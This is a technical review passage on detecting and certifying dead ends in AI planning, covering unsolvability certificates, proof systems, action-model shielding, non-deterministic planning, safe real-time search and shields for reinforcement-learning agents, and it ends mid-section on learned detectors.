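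Some agents learn a model instead. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that try out several steps in a learned world model before acting in the real environment. Like a planner, such an agent can reach a dead end without real consequences, but it can find only the dead ends that exist in its model. If the model wrongly predicts that a deleted file can be restored, the agent won't find the dead end that deleting it creates.

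The agent also has to use the model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Models as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues) found that language-model agents given access to world models almost never consulted them. When they did, the results were often worse than acting without looking ahead.

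## How can a claim that no plan exists be checked?

The detectors described so far are sound in theory, but a bug in an implementation can still cause false alarms. When a planner finds a plan, anyone can check it by carrying out the actions in order and seeing whether the goal is true at the end. A planner that prints "no solution found" gives no actions to carry out. According to Eriksson, researchers usually prove the algorithm correct on paper and test the program on problems whose answers they know. Neither step guarantees that the program is right about a new problem.

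One approach is to prove the whole planner correct. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) did this for one planner using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Most leading planners are too complex for that. The alternative is to have the planner produce an unsolvability certificate with its answer, which a separate, much simpler program then checks. This shows only that one answer is right, but it works even if the planner has bugs, as long as the checker is correct.

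### Inductive certificates

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, based their certificates on traps. An inductive certificate for a state *s* is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. The set contains *s*.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is applicable in a state of the set leads to a state of the set.

A certificate that *s* is a dead end is a set of states that contains *s*, contains no goal state, and cannot be left by any action. Such a set exists exactly when *s* is a dead end. If there is one, every sequence of actions from *s* stays inside it and never reaches a goal state. Conversely, if *s* is a dead end, the set of all states reachable from *s*, including *s* itself, is a certificate, because it contains no goal state and any action in a reachable state leads to another reachable state.

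For the truck problem with 2 units of fuel, the ten reachable states are therefore a certificate. A shorter one ignores package 2 and describes each situation by the truck's position, its fuel and the place of package 1:

| Situation | What the truck can do |
|---|---|
| (A, 2, B) | Drive to B: (B, 1, B). Drive to C: (C, 1, B). |
| (B, 1, B) | Load: (B, 1, truck). Drive to A: (A, 0, B). |
| (B, 1, truck) | Unload: (B, 1, B). Drive to A: (A, 0, truck). |
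| (C, 1, B) | Drive to A: (A, 0, B). |
| (A, 0, B) | Nothing, because the tank is empty and the package is elsewhere. |
| (A, 0, truck) | Unload: (A, 0, A). |
| (A, 0, A) | Load: (A, 0, truck). |

Loading or unloading package 2 changes none of the three entries. Every result in the right-hand column also appears on the left, so no action leads out of the set. The set contains the start, which is in the first row, but no goal state, because no row has package 1 at C.

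Each row covers four states, one for each place package 2 can be, which makes 28 states in all. Only ten of them are reachable, but a certificate can include unreachable states and still be valid. Allowing them often makes the certificate much shorter.

### Describing the set compactly

On large problems, a certificate can't list its states one by one. It has to describe them with a logical formula, and the checker has to test the three conditions without listing the states either. The third condition is the hardest. For each action, the checker looks for a state that satisfies the formula before the action but not after it. With arbitrary formulas this search is NP-complete, so Eriksson and colleagues use formats in which it takes only polynomial time:

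- **Binary decision diagrams** are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about single facts. The questions always come in the same order, and identical parts of the chart are merged.
- **Horn formulas** are lists of conditions such as "if these facts are true, so is that one" or "these facts are never all true together".
- **2-CNF formulas** are lists of conditions that each involve at most two facts.

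Seven conditions are enough for the truck problem, and they fit both the Horn and the 2-CNF format:

- Package 1 is not at C.
- The truck is not at C with package 1 on board.
- The truck is not at A with 1 unit of fuel.
- The truck is not at B with 2 units.
- The truck is not at C with 2 units.
- Package 1 is not in the truck while there are 2 units.
- Package 1 is not at A while there are 2 units.

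All seven statements are true at the start, and reaching the goal would make the first statement false. None can be the first to become false, because any action that would make one false requires a state that another rules out. For example, package 1 can get to C only if the truck is at C with the package on board and unloads it there. To reach that state, the truck would have to leave A either with 1 unit of fuel or with 2 units and the package, and the list rules out both.

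These conditions describe 56 states, twice as many as the table does. But adding 20 more packages would leave the list of conditions unchanged, while the number of possible states would grow about a trillion-fold.

The heuristic *h*<sup>2</sup> produces certificates of this kind because it finds pairs of facts that can't occur together. For the delete relaxation, the certificate is the statement that every fact found unreachable is false. Pattern databases and the usual form of merge-and-shrink yield decision diagrams, and the traps that Trapper computes can also be turned into certificates.

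### Splitting a certificate into parts

Some sets can't be described compactly by a single formula of the right kind. For instance, combining the pairs found by *h*<sup>2</sup> may require a very large decision diagram, although each pair alone needs only a small one. A certificate can therefore consist of several formulas.

In a conjunctive certificate, a state belongs to the set if it satisfies all the formulas. To keep checking fast, Eriksson and colleagues require that for each formula and each action, at most *r* of the formulas are enough to show that the action can't make that formula false. The truck's list needs only *r* = 1. For example, the condition that the truck is not at C with package 1 on board shows by itself that unloading can't put the package at C.

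In a disjunctive certificate, a state belongs to the set if it satisfies at least one formula. This suits a planner that has searched many states. Each state it explored gets its own formula, and each state that a heuristic flagged gets that heuristic's certificate. Every action from a state in the set then leads to a state that also satisfies at least one of the formulas.

To test the idea, Eriksson and colleagues modified the planner Fast Downward to write certificates as decision diagrams, and wrote a separate program to check them. They used 702 unsolvable problems and limited the planner to 30 minutes and the checker to 4 hours. The heuristic *h*<sup>max</sup> detects the same dead ends as the delete relaxation.

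| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable | Also wrote a certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*<sup>max</sup> | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

With *h*<sup>max</sup>, writing certificates made the planner run out of time or memory on more than a third of the problems it could otherwise solve. Some certificates remained unverified only because the checker ran out of time or, in some of the merge-and-shrink cases, memory. Neither program had been optimised, so these figures probably overstate the time and memory required.

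### Proofs made of small steps

The 2017 certificates couldn't cover a planner that used *h*<sup>2</sup> and merge-and-shrink together, because the two need different formats. They were also hard to debug, because an invalid certificate gave little indication of which part of the planner's reasoning had failed. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) therefore broke the argument that no plan exists into small steps.

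Their proofs show that more and more sets of states are "dead", meaning that no plan from the start passes through them. Dead sets can contain both dead ends and states that can't be reached from the start. Most of the 11 rules are very simple, such as the rule that the union of two dead sets is dead. The central one generalises the inductive certificate: if every action from a set *S* leads either back into *S* or into a set already known to be dead, and *S* contains no goal state, then *S* is dead too. A similar rule works backwards from the goal. The proof is complete once it has shown that the start or every goal state is dead.

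Here is such a proof for the 2-unit truck problem, based on a search with the delete relaxation, which explores five states and discards three:

1. In each of the three discarded states, the truck is at A with an empty tank. Each is dead, because it has an inductive certificate.
2. The set of all three is dead, because a union of dead sets is dead.
3. Every action from the five explored states leads to one of those five or to one of the three discarded states.
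4. None of the five explored states is a goal state, so by the central rule all five are dead.
5. The start is one of the five, so the problem has no solution.

The checker needs a calculation to verify statements about particular states, such as the one in step 3. For the other statements, it only has to match each step to a rule, without considering what the sets mean. Each certificate in step 1 can use whichever format suits the heuristic that flagged the state, so a planner can combine heuristics freely.

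In practice, the new proofs also raised the number of verified answers on 697 problems from 125 to 167 with *h*<sup>max</sup> and from 163 to 184 with merge-and-shrink. In one extreme case, a proof took up 60 kilobytes, while the old certificate took up 19.2 gigabytes. Combining merge-and-shrink with *h*<sup>2</sup>, which the old format didn't allow, gave 204 answers, of which 195 were verified.

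Steinmetz and Hoffmann's search with learning did best, with 383 verified answers out of 385. By the end of the search, its detector flags the starting state as a dead end, so the proof can leave out the search and show only why that state is a dead end.

At first, however, the checker rejected this planner's proofs in two domains. The planner's answers were right, but Eriksson and colleagues found that the program computed a stronger heuristic than the one described in the published paper. The stronger heuristic also used known pairs of incompatible facts, and adding those pairs to the proofs solved the problem.

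### Proofs from SAT solvers

Some planners translate a planning problem into logical formulas and pass them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. SAT solvers have their own certificates for formulas that can't be satisfied, and the main SAT solver competition has required them since 2013.

A traditional SAT planner checks for a plan with no steps, then one step, then two, and so on. On an unsolvable problem this can continue almost indefinitely. *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) covers property directed reachability, a method that can stop once it has shown that no plan exists. It keeps a series of formulas and makes them stricter as it searches. Formula *i* is true in every state from which the goal is at most *i* steps away, and possibly in some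 others. If two neighbouring formulas become identical and the initial state doesn't satisfy them, allowing more steps won't help, so there is no plan.

The paper's example is a broken forklift that has to lift a crate from the ground to the top of a stack. The forklift starts lowered. The formulas converge to "the crate is on top or the forklift is raised". Neither is true at the start, and no action can make either true while both are false. The negation, "the crate is not on top and the forklift is not raised", is therefore an inductive certificate.

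Eriksson and Helmert extended the proof system to allow certificates from a SAT solver. Their experiment used a version of the method that needs no such certificates. It solved 388 of 704 problems and wrote proofs for 384, and 382 of those were verified. The proofs averaged less than half a megabyte because the method, like Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner, doesn't have to document every state it has explored.

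### Proofs that can count

A planner may also claim that its plan is the cheapest. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, introduced a certificate that covers both this claim and unsolvability. It proves that no plan costs less than some bound *B*, using a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of getting there:

1. The set contains the start with cost 0.
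2. If it contains a state with cost *c*, and an action with cost *k* leads from there to another state, it also contains that state with cost *c* + *k*, provided this is below *B*.
3. It contains no goal state with a cost below *B*.

If each action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan for the truck with 5 units costs 9, and a certificate with *B* = 9 proves that no plan costs less. A certificate proves that a problem has no solution if *B* exceeds the highest cost a plan could have without visiting a state twice. The truck problem with 2 units has 144 possible states, so such a plan could have at most 143 actions, and *B* = 144 is enough. The certificate stores costs as binary numbers, so a large bound is not a problem in itself.

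The certificates consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which count each true fact as 1 and each false fact as 0, and require a weighted sum of these values to reach a certain number. They easily express arguments about quantities. For example, the argument that two single-use spanners can't tighten three nuts needs only the constraint that the number of loose nuts minus the number of unused spanners is at least 1. Ordinary logical conditions would have to spell out the possible combinations of nuts and spanners.

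Dold and colleagues wrote each proof in enough detail to be checked by VeriPB, an existing program that researchers also use for other optimisation problems. They showed that A*, the standard search algorithm for finding optimal plans, can produce these proofs when it uses pattern databases or *h*<sup>max</sup> as its heuristic, and that doing so increases its running time by at most a constant factor. They expected the approach to work for many other planners but had not yet shown this.

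The original argument that a valid lower-bound certificate rules out cheaper plans was a proof on paper. In mid-2026, Traytel translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle, mostly using AI models, in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the central theorem with guidance from Traytel, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest, including the results about A*, with little help.

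A mistake by one of these models can't turn a false statement into a theorem, because a small core program in Isabelle checks every step. People still have to make sure that the definitions describe planning correctly. Traytel simplified one proof rule, which leaves out the paper's claims about proof length. The theorem establishes that the format can be trusted, but a checker still has to implement it correctly.

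### Proving that a disaster can't happen

The same methods work if the "goal" is something that must never happen. Chip designers already use them this way, describing a circuit's unsafe states and trying to prove that it can't reach any of them. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) showed that the certificates of Dold and colleagues can be converted into the ones used for circuits. In 2024, the main competition for circuit-checking programs began to require certificates, and 21 of those submitted were invalid. Checking a certificate usually took only a fraction of the time the program had needed to produce it.

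Suppose the disaster is that the truck gets stranded at B or C with an empty tank. If the truck starts with 2 units of fuel, it can be at A with 2 units, at B or C with 1, or at A with none. No drive leads out of this set, and none of its states has the truck at B or C with an empty tank, so the set is a certificate that the truck can't get stranded there, although it can't finish its job either.

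Sound detectors are more useful to an agent when the goal they check is a disaster instead of the agent's task. If the goal is the task, "don't know" gives no assurance that the task can still be completed. If the goal is a disaster, "dead end" means that nothing the agent does can cause it, and a sound detector never gives this answer wrongly. The agent can treat "don't know" as a warning that the disaster may be possible. It may then refuse some harmless moves, but it won't mistake a state that can lead to the disaster for a safe one.

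However, most useful agents could cause a disaster if they acted badly enough, so no certificate exists unless somebody restricts their actions. The truck with 5 units can get stranded, for instance by driving back and forth between A and B until the tank is empty. A rule against leaving A with only 1 unit prevents this, but it also makes the job impossible, because the deliveries take five drives and the last one has to leave A with 1 unit.

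### Changing the actions until the disaster is impossible

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to find such restrictions automatically. In its example of a company's approval process, staff can complete an application once the documents are in, approve a completed application, and escalate an application if there are concerns about the client. No application should be both approved and escalated, but a planner finds a way to do both by completing the application, escalating it, and then approving it.

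The program may add a precondition to an action, remove a fact from its add list or put one on its delete list. Such changes can only rule out plans and never make new ones possible. The aim is to make the disaster unreachable with as few changes as possible. Pozanco and colleagues compared three approaches:

- **Block every plan.** A planner lists all the ways to reach the disaster without visiting a state twice, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of changes that blocks them all.
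- **Block one plan at a time.** A planner finds a way to reach the disaster, the program makes a change that blocks it, and the planner tries again. If the program tries all single changes before any pairs, and so on, it is guaranteed to find the fewest changes.
- **Remove one ingredient.** The program picks a fact that the disaster requires and that is not already true, and removes it from the add list of every action. It chooses the fact that the fewest actions add.

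Removing one ingredient was the fastest approach and the only one to succeed on all 90 test problems. No other method solved more than 49 with a limit of half an hour per problem. On a set of artificial problems, however, removing one ingredient made 47.8% more changes than necessary on average. Blocking every plan often failed because there were too many plans to list. When the planner listed only ten, blocking them usually left other ways to reach the disaster.

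After each repair, Pozanco and colleagues reran a planner to confirm that it found no plan. An unsolvability certificate would be a stronger check, since it wouldn't depend on that planner being free of bugs.

A repair can also satisfy the definition without making anything safer. In the approval example, one possible repair requires the client to be safe before an application can be approved. Another removes "escalated" from the add list of the escalation action. Staff could then still escalate a case and approve it, but the model would no longer record the escalation. In a problem about stacking blocks, the program disabled an action by requiring a block to be on top of itself. Restricting the allowed changes can prevent such repairs, but somebody has to decide which changes people can enforce in the real system. The method also doesn't check whether the system can still do its ordinary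 work.

### The proof covers the model, not the world

A certificate, like a relaxation, is only as reliable as the action model. If the model leaves out a way to reach a disaster, a dangerous agent may be certified as safe, which is usually worse than wrongly ruling out a task.

Suppose a strong headwind sometimes makes a drive use 2 units of fuel instead of 1. A truck that leaves A with 2 units can then get stranded at B, although the certificate rules this out. The proof is correct for the model, but the model omits the headwind, so no checker can find the mistake. If somebody adds the headwind as another action, the checker immediately finds that this action leads out of the set.

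*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* covers planning problems whose actions take time and can overlap. It translates these problems into a form that existing certifying software can handle, so its certificates are reliable only if both the action model and the translation are correct.

The model doesn't have to be exact for a certificate to hold in the real world. The starting state must be in the set, the description of the disaster must cover every case that matters, and no real event may lead out of the set, including events the agent doesn't cause, such as the weather or another person's actions. The model can therefore safely allow more than can really happen. If nobody knows whether the wind will blow, the model can include both the drive with wind and the drive without it. Fewer certificates will then pass, but any that do will hold in either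 case.

Because a checker can test a set against one action at a time, an agent that gets a new tool doesn't need a completely new proof. If the tool's description is correct and none of its actions leads out of the set, the old certificate still holds. If one of them does, the agent has no proof that it is safe until somebody finds another set or restricts the tool, though the disaster may still be unreachable.

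## How can an agent avoid dead ends when outcomes are uncertain and time is short?

Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning covers actions with several possible outcomes, such as driving when there may be a headwind. The planner's model lists every possible outcome of each action, and the agent observes which one occurred before it acts again. A fixed sequence of actions is rarely enough, so the planner searches for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state the agent may reach.

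A policy counts as a solution if the goal stays reachable from every state the policy can lead to. Planners assume that if the agent keeps repeating an action in the same state, each possible outcome will eventually occur. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, call a state a dead end if no such solution exists from there. This definition is broader than the one for ordinary planning because it includes states from which the agent could still reach the goal with luck.

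### Removing risky actions until nothing changes

To find these dead ends, Hofmann and Geffner use an algorithm that builds up a set *D*, which is empty at first:

1. In every state outside *D*, remove each action that has at least one outcome in *D*.
2. Add to *D* every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal, even with the best luck.
3. Repeat both steps until *D* stops growing.

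Suppose a truck at A has to get to C, and these are the only actions:

| Position | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valley road | C, or back at A if the road is flooded |
| A | Hill road | B |
| B | Main road | C, or the pass if there is a diversion |
| Pass | Icy road | C, or the ditch |
| Ditch | None | |

With C, the goal, there are five states. The algorithm needs four rounds:

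| Round | Action removed | State added to *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ditch |
| 2 | Icy road | Pass |
| 3 | Main road | B |
| 4 | Hill road | None |

B stays out of *D* in the second round because the main road may lead straight to C. In the third round the algorithm removes the main road because it may also lead to the pass, which is now in *D*. A still has the valley road, so it is not a dead end. The truck may have to set out several times, but it never risks ending up in the ditch.

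If the agent could choose the outcomes, only the ditch would be a dead end. From B, the truck would take the main road and arrive at C. Planners often solve this easier problem because ordinary planning methods work on it. Any dead end in the easier problem is also a dead end in the original, so the relaxations that planners use for ordinary problems still give sound detectors. But these detectors miss B and the pass, where the truck fails only through bad luck.

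The algorithm forbids an action if it can lead to a dead end, but allows it if the agent can recover from any failure. In one of Hofmann and Geffner's test domains, an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam. She is allowed to walk, because if she falls off she can return to the ladder and try again. She is not allowed to jump over a section, because she may break her leg and never move again.

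Hofmann and Geffner proved that the algorithm finds all the dead ends and nothing else. However, it has to list every state, so they apply it only to small problems.

### How PRP forbids actions

PRP, a planner from 2012, looks for dead ends only where its own plans might lead. *PRP Rebooted*, which introduces its successor PR2, describes the method they share:

1. Find a plan as if the agent could choose the outcomes.
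2. For each outcome that the plan didn't count on, find a plan from the resulting state.
3. If there is none, that state is a dead end. Generalise it to a nogood, using the delete relaxation as the test.
4. For each action that could produce a state matching the nogood, work out what must be true beforehand. This is the action's precondition, plus any part of the nogood that the outcome doesn't itself bring about. Forbid the action in all states where these conditions hold.
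5. Plan again without the forbidden actions.

In the road example, the planner may start with the hill road and the main road. It then has to plan for a diversion to the pass, and from there for a slide into the ditch, where it finds no plan. The truck's cargo makes no difference, so the nogood is "truck in the ditch". The icy road can lead to the ditch and has the precondition "truck at the pass", so the planner forbids the icy road at the pass for any cargo. That leaves no plan from the pass, so it forbids the main road at B, and eventually the hill road at A.

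PR2 also checks each new plan for dead ends one unexpected outcome away before accepting it. Its largest improvement is a distance estimate that adds a penalty for actions that may be forbidden. It penalizes these actions rather than excluding them because the delete relaxation can't determine whether they will be forbidden when the agent needs them, and excluding them could cause false alarms. In a comparison on 800 problems from 18 domains, with each domain worth one point, PR2 scored 17.75 and PRP 13.65. Without the new estimate, PR2 lost 2.8 points. The comparison also uncovered a bug in PRP, which had declared three easy problems unsolvable.

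### When no policy is certain to succeed

If the valley road closes for good, every route to C risks the ditch, and the algorithm puts A in *D* as well. Because it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as certain failure, it can't help a driver who has to go anyway choose between risky routes.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study problems in which each action has a cost and its outcomes have known probabilities. For them, a dead end is a state from which every policy has zero chance of reaching the goal. They distinguish three classes of problem:

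- **Avoidable dead ends (SSPADE).** At least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the start. The best policy is the one among these with the lowest expected cost.
- **Unavoidable dead ends with a finite penalty (fSSPUDE).** Someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a much cheaper flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight makes sense. The best policy has the lowest expected cost, including a penalty *D* for failure.
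- **Unavoidable dead ends with an infinite penalty (iSSPUDE).** Climbers on Mount Everest can't rule out a fatal accident, and may consider no price high enough for their lives. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so comparing costs is useless. The best policy first maximises the chance of success. Cost matters only between policies with the same chance, and only for attempts that succeed.

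In the second class, the expected cost *J*(*s*) from a state *s* that is not a goal satisfies

*J*(*s*) = min { *D*, min<sub>*a*</sub> [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *J*(*s′*) ] },

where *C* is the cost of an action and *T* the probability of each outcome. The agent can give up at any time and pay *D*. Without this option, a state with a small chance of success could count as worse than a dead end, because the agent would have to pay for an attempt that would probably fail.

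Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which the two criteria can disagree. One action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If *D* is the penalty for a dead end, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + *D*/2. When *D* is 3, this is 2.5, so an agent using the finite-penalty criterion chooses the risky action and fails half the time, while an agent that puts success first chooses the certain action. When *D* is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, and above 4 the two criteria agree.

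Every problem has such a threshold, but Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to find it in advance. They guessed a penalty of 500 for 21 competition problems, and it was high enough for all of them. Solving the problems this way was at least ten times faster than maximising the chance of success first.

Putting success first can also be unreasonable, because it accepts any increase in cost for any increase in the probability of success. Suppose one route costs 1 and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs 1,000 and succeeds 91% of the time. The success-first criterion always picks the second route. With a finite penalty for failure, the second route is better only if the penalty exceeds 99,900. The goal of avoiding dead ends doesn't determine which route to take, so somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

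### Moving before the plan is complete

A moving robot may have to choose its next action before it has found a complete route. In real-time search, the agent examines a limited number of states, moves towards the most promising one, and searches again from its new position. Cserna and colleagues tested a standard real-time search method in two simulated worlds. In one, the agent crosses a grid full of moving obstacles, with bunkers where nothing can hit it. In the other, it drives a racing car whose speed can change by at most 1 per step in each direction. The method often crashed, even when it could examine 1,000 states per action. On the racetrack, its distance estimate contributed to the crashes by favouring states close to the goal, where the car tends to be going fast.

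Their own method, SafeRTS, divides its time between looking for the goal and looking for a way out, meaning a route to a state that the user has marked as safe:

1. It searches towards the goal, at first examining only ten states.
2. It picks the most promising state at the edge of this search and looks for a route from there to a safe state. An estimate guides it, such as the distance to the nearest bunker or the number of steps the car needs to stop.
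3. If it finds a route, it records that the states along it have a way out. If it runs out of effort, it doubles the limit for the next round.
4. When time is up, it finds the most promising path that includes a state with a known way out, and moves to that state. If there is none, it stays where it is, if it can.

SafeRTS therefore needs no dead-end detector, but it may avoid harmless states because it hasn't found a way out of them.

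The main version of SafeRTS never failed in the experiments, and in traffic it took only slightly longer than a planner that could work out the whole route in advance. A version that only noticed safe states it happened to come across was not reliable. Another version first searched up to ten steps in every direction for a safe state. It was much safer than the standard method, but slow, because it kept its speed low enough to stop within that distance. In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) later developed a method and proved that it does at least as well as SafeRTS.

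The 2018 paper proves that one version of SafeRTS stays safe and eventually reaches the goal under several conditions, including that the start and the goal are safe, the goal is reachable from every safe state, and the agent can wait in any safe state. No method can guarantee this in every problem. Suppose the only road forks, with the goal at the end of one branch and a dead end on the other. If the branches look identical as far as the agent can search, any rule for choosing between them will pick the dead end in some version of the problem.

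### Planning between safe states

*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) extends the idea of safe states to worlds with events the agent doesn't control. In the paper, a state is safe if no sequence of these events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing. In one test domain, an underwater vehicle collects samples while ships pass through the area. In the other, based on the computer game Perestroika, the agent crosses platforms, some of which shrink and disappear.

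The agent needs a robust plan to get from one safe state to the next, meaning a sequence of actions that works whatever events occur. There are too many combinations of events to check one by one, so the planner tracks the facts that events might have made true by each step, and those they might have made false. It assumes an event can happen if its precondition might be true, but allows an action only if its precondition is certain to be true. The planner therefore never accepts a plan that could fail, though it may reject some that would work.

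For example, suppose the vehicle has to cross a shipping lane. It needs 5 steps to cross, and a ship needs 8 to get in its way, so the crossing is safe. Later on the route, the ship has enough time to interfere. The vehicle therefore stops in a safe place, checks where the ship is, and plans a route behind it.

Chrpa and colleagues' agent first looks for a robust plan for the whole task. If it finds none, it makes an ordinary plan with a limit on how many unsafe actions can occur in a row, and raises the limit until a plan exists. It then carries out as much of the plan as is robust, stopping in a safe state each time. Chrpa and colleagues compared this with three other methods, running each 100 times on six problems per domain. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates.

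| Method | Underwater vehicle | Perestroika |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98% | 1–24% |
| Replan after every event | 47–93% | 0–15% |
| Head for safety when a state looks dangerous | 80–100% | 83–100% |
| Plan between safe states | 100% | 100% |

They also gave PRP the same problems, with events written as possible outcomes of actions. It solved the simplest problem in 987 seconds and none of the others within half an hour. Planning between safe states took an average of 0.4 seconds on the simplest problem.

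PRP's kind of solution can handle some situations that a robust plan can't. Suppose the agent has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row. A careful agent could step onto the first, look at the other two, and step back if they were too small. No fixed sequence of actions is robust here, because the last platform may vanish under the agent. Chrpa and colleagues' agent would therefore wait in a safe place forever. Their method also needs an expert to describe the safe states, and Chrpa (2024) points out that it assumes the events between two actions don't interfere with one another.

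### Shields for learned agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Developers often discourage accidents by subtracting reward for them. Because this penalty is finite, the agent may still risk an accident if the expected reward outweighs it, and it may have to cause accidents before it learns to avoid them. A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

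*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to build shields for learning agents. Its example is a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. The method starts with the set of unsafe states, such as being over the edge. It then adds every state in which every available action could lead to a state already in the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The shield blocks any action that could lead into the set. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

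If the ditch is the unsafe state, this calculation also marks the pass and B as unsafe and blocks the hill road, just as Hofmann and Geffner's algorithm does. Unlike that algorithm, a shield doesn't normally require a path to the goal. If the truck could park at B forever, the shield would treat B as safe, even though the truck might never be able to leave without risking the ditch. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can also keep the goal reachable, such as by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. The agent still has to make progress towards the goal by itself.

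A shield doesn't require a complete model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. Once the valve has opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The level could therefore rise by 6 litres before the valve can close again, so a shield has to stop the agent from opening it at 94 litres or more. It also has to stop the agent from closing the valve at 3 litres or less. The shield doesn't need a model of how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect safety, and the agent can learn it.

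In Könighofer and colleagues' first demonstration, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but unshielded agents don't always learn to be safe. In one test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

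Assuming the worst can rule out too much, so some shields allow a small risk. In another demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone into a long detour around the buildings. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between them at a slightly greater distance from the walls. With these shields, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

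Such a threshold does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent takes four steps, and its risk of disaster over all four must not exceed 10%. At each step it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. A typical shield allows the risky action at the first step, because the agent could still stay within the limit by choosing safe actions from then on. If nothing has gone wrong, the shield allows the risky action again at the next step for the same reason. An agent that takes it every time has a 34% chance of disaster.

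*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep risk within a set limit without interfering with some acceptable policies. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a fatal action and a harmless one, and the risk of death must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow the fatal action in both rooms, which means it also allows a policy that chooses the fatal action every time.

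A shield that guarantees the limit must therefore block some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues developed one that gradually allows more as it processes records of the agent's past behavior. In their experiments it was much less restrictive than the other shields with the same guarantee, but it can need many records.

These probabilistic guarantees require more knowledge than the guarantee in the water tank example. Heck and colleagues assume a known Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of every outcome. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) presents a method that guarantees safety during training and testing, but only if the parts of the model that affect safety are known. Könighofer and colleagues note that developers can omit anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination, and that current methods can handle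 billions of states. But a shield won't prevent a crash if the drone's vision system misclassifies a wall as open sky.

Other recent shields rely on data instead of a known model. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent is learning and adjusts what it allows accordingly. Safety and learning conflict here, because the agent sometimes has to try actions that the current shield would block in order to improve the estimates. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) must be given an initial set of states with a known way of staying safe. It uses some of the agent's experience to enlarge this set and separate data to certify the result.

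## Can dead-end detection be learned from examples?

The detectors described so far start from a written action model. A program can also learn to recognise dead ends from examples, and what it can learn depends on their source. If it has a simulator for small problems, it can label every state correctly by exhaustive search. A record of past attempts shows only how each one ended, not whether a failed attempt could still have succeeded.

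### Rules learned from small problems

Ståhlberg and colleagues had a program look for rules that identify the dead ends of a whole domain, whatever the size of the problem. It works in three steps:

1. **Label the states.** The program takes a few dozen small problems or fewer and visits every reachable state. It labels a state solvable if some path leads from it to a goal, and otherwise a dead end. For training, it keeps only dead ends that are one action away from a solvable state, because these are the ones a search needs to catch.
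2. **Generate features.** A feature is a yes-or-no statement that counts objects, such as "there are more loose nuts than carried spanners". The program builds up to 80,000 descriptions of objects from the terms in the domain's own action model, then compares how many objects fit each.
3. **Find a formula.** A learning algorithm combines features into a formula that is true of dead ends and false of solvable states.

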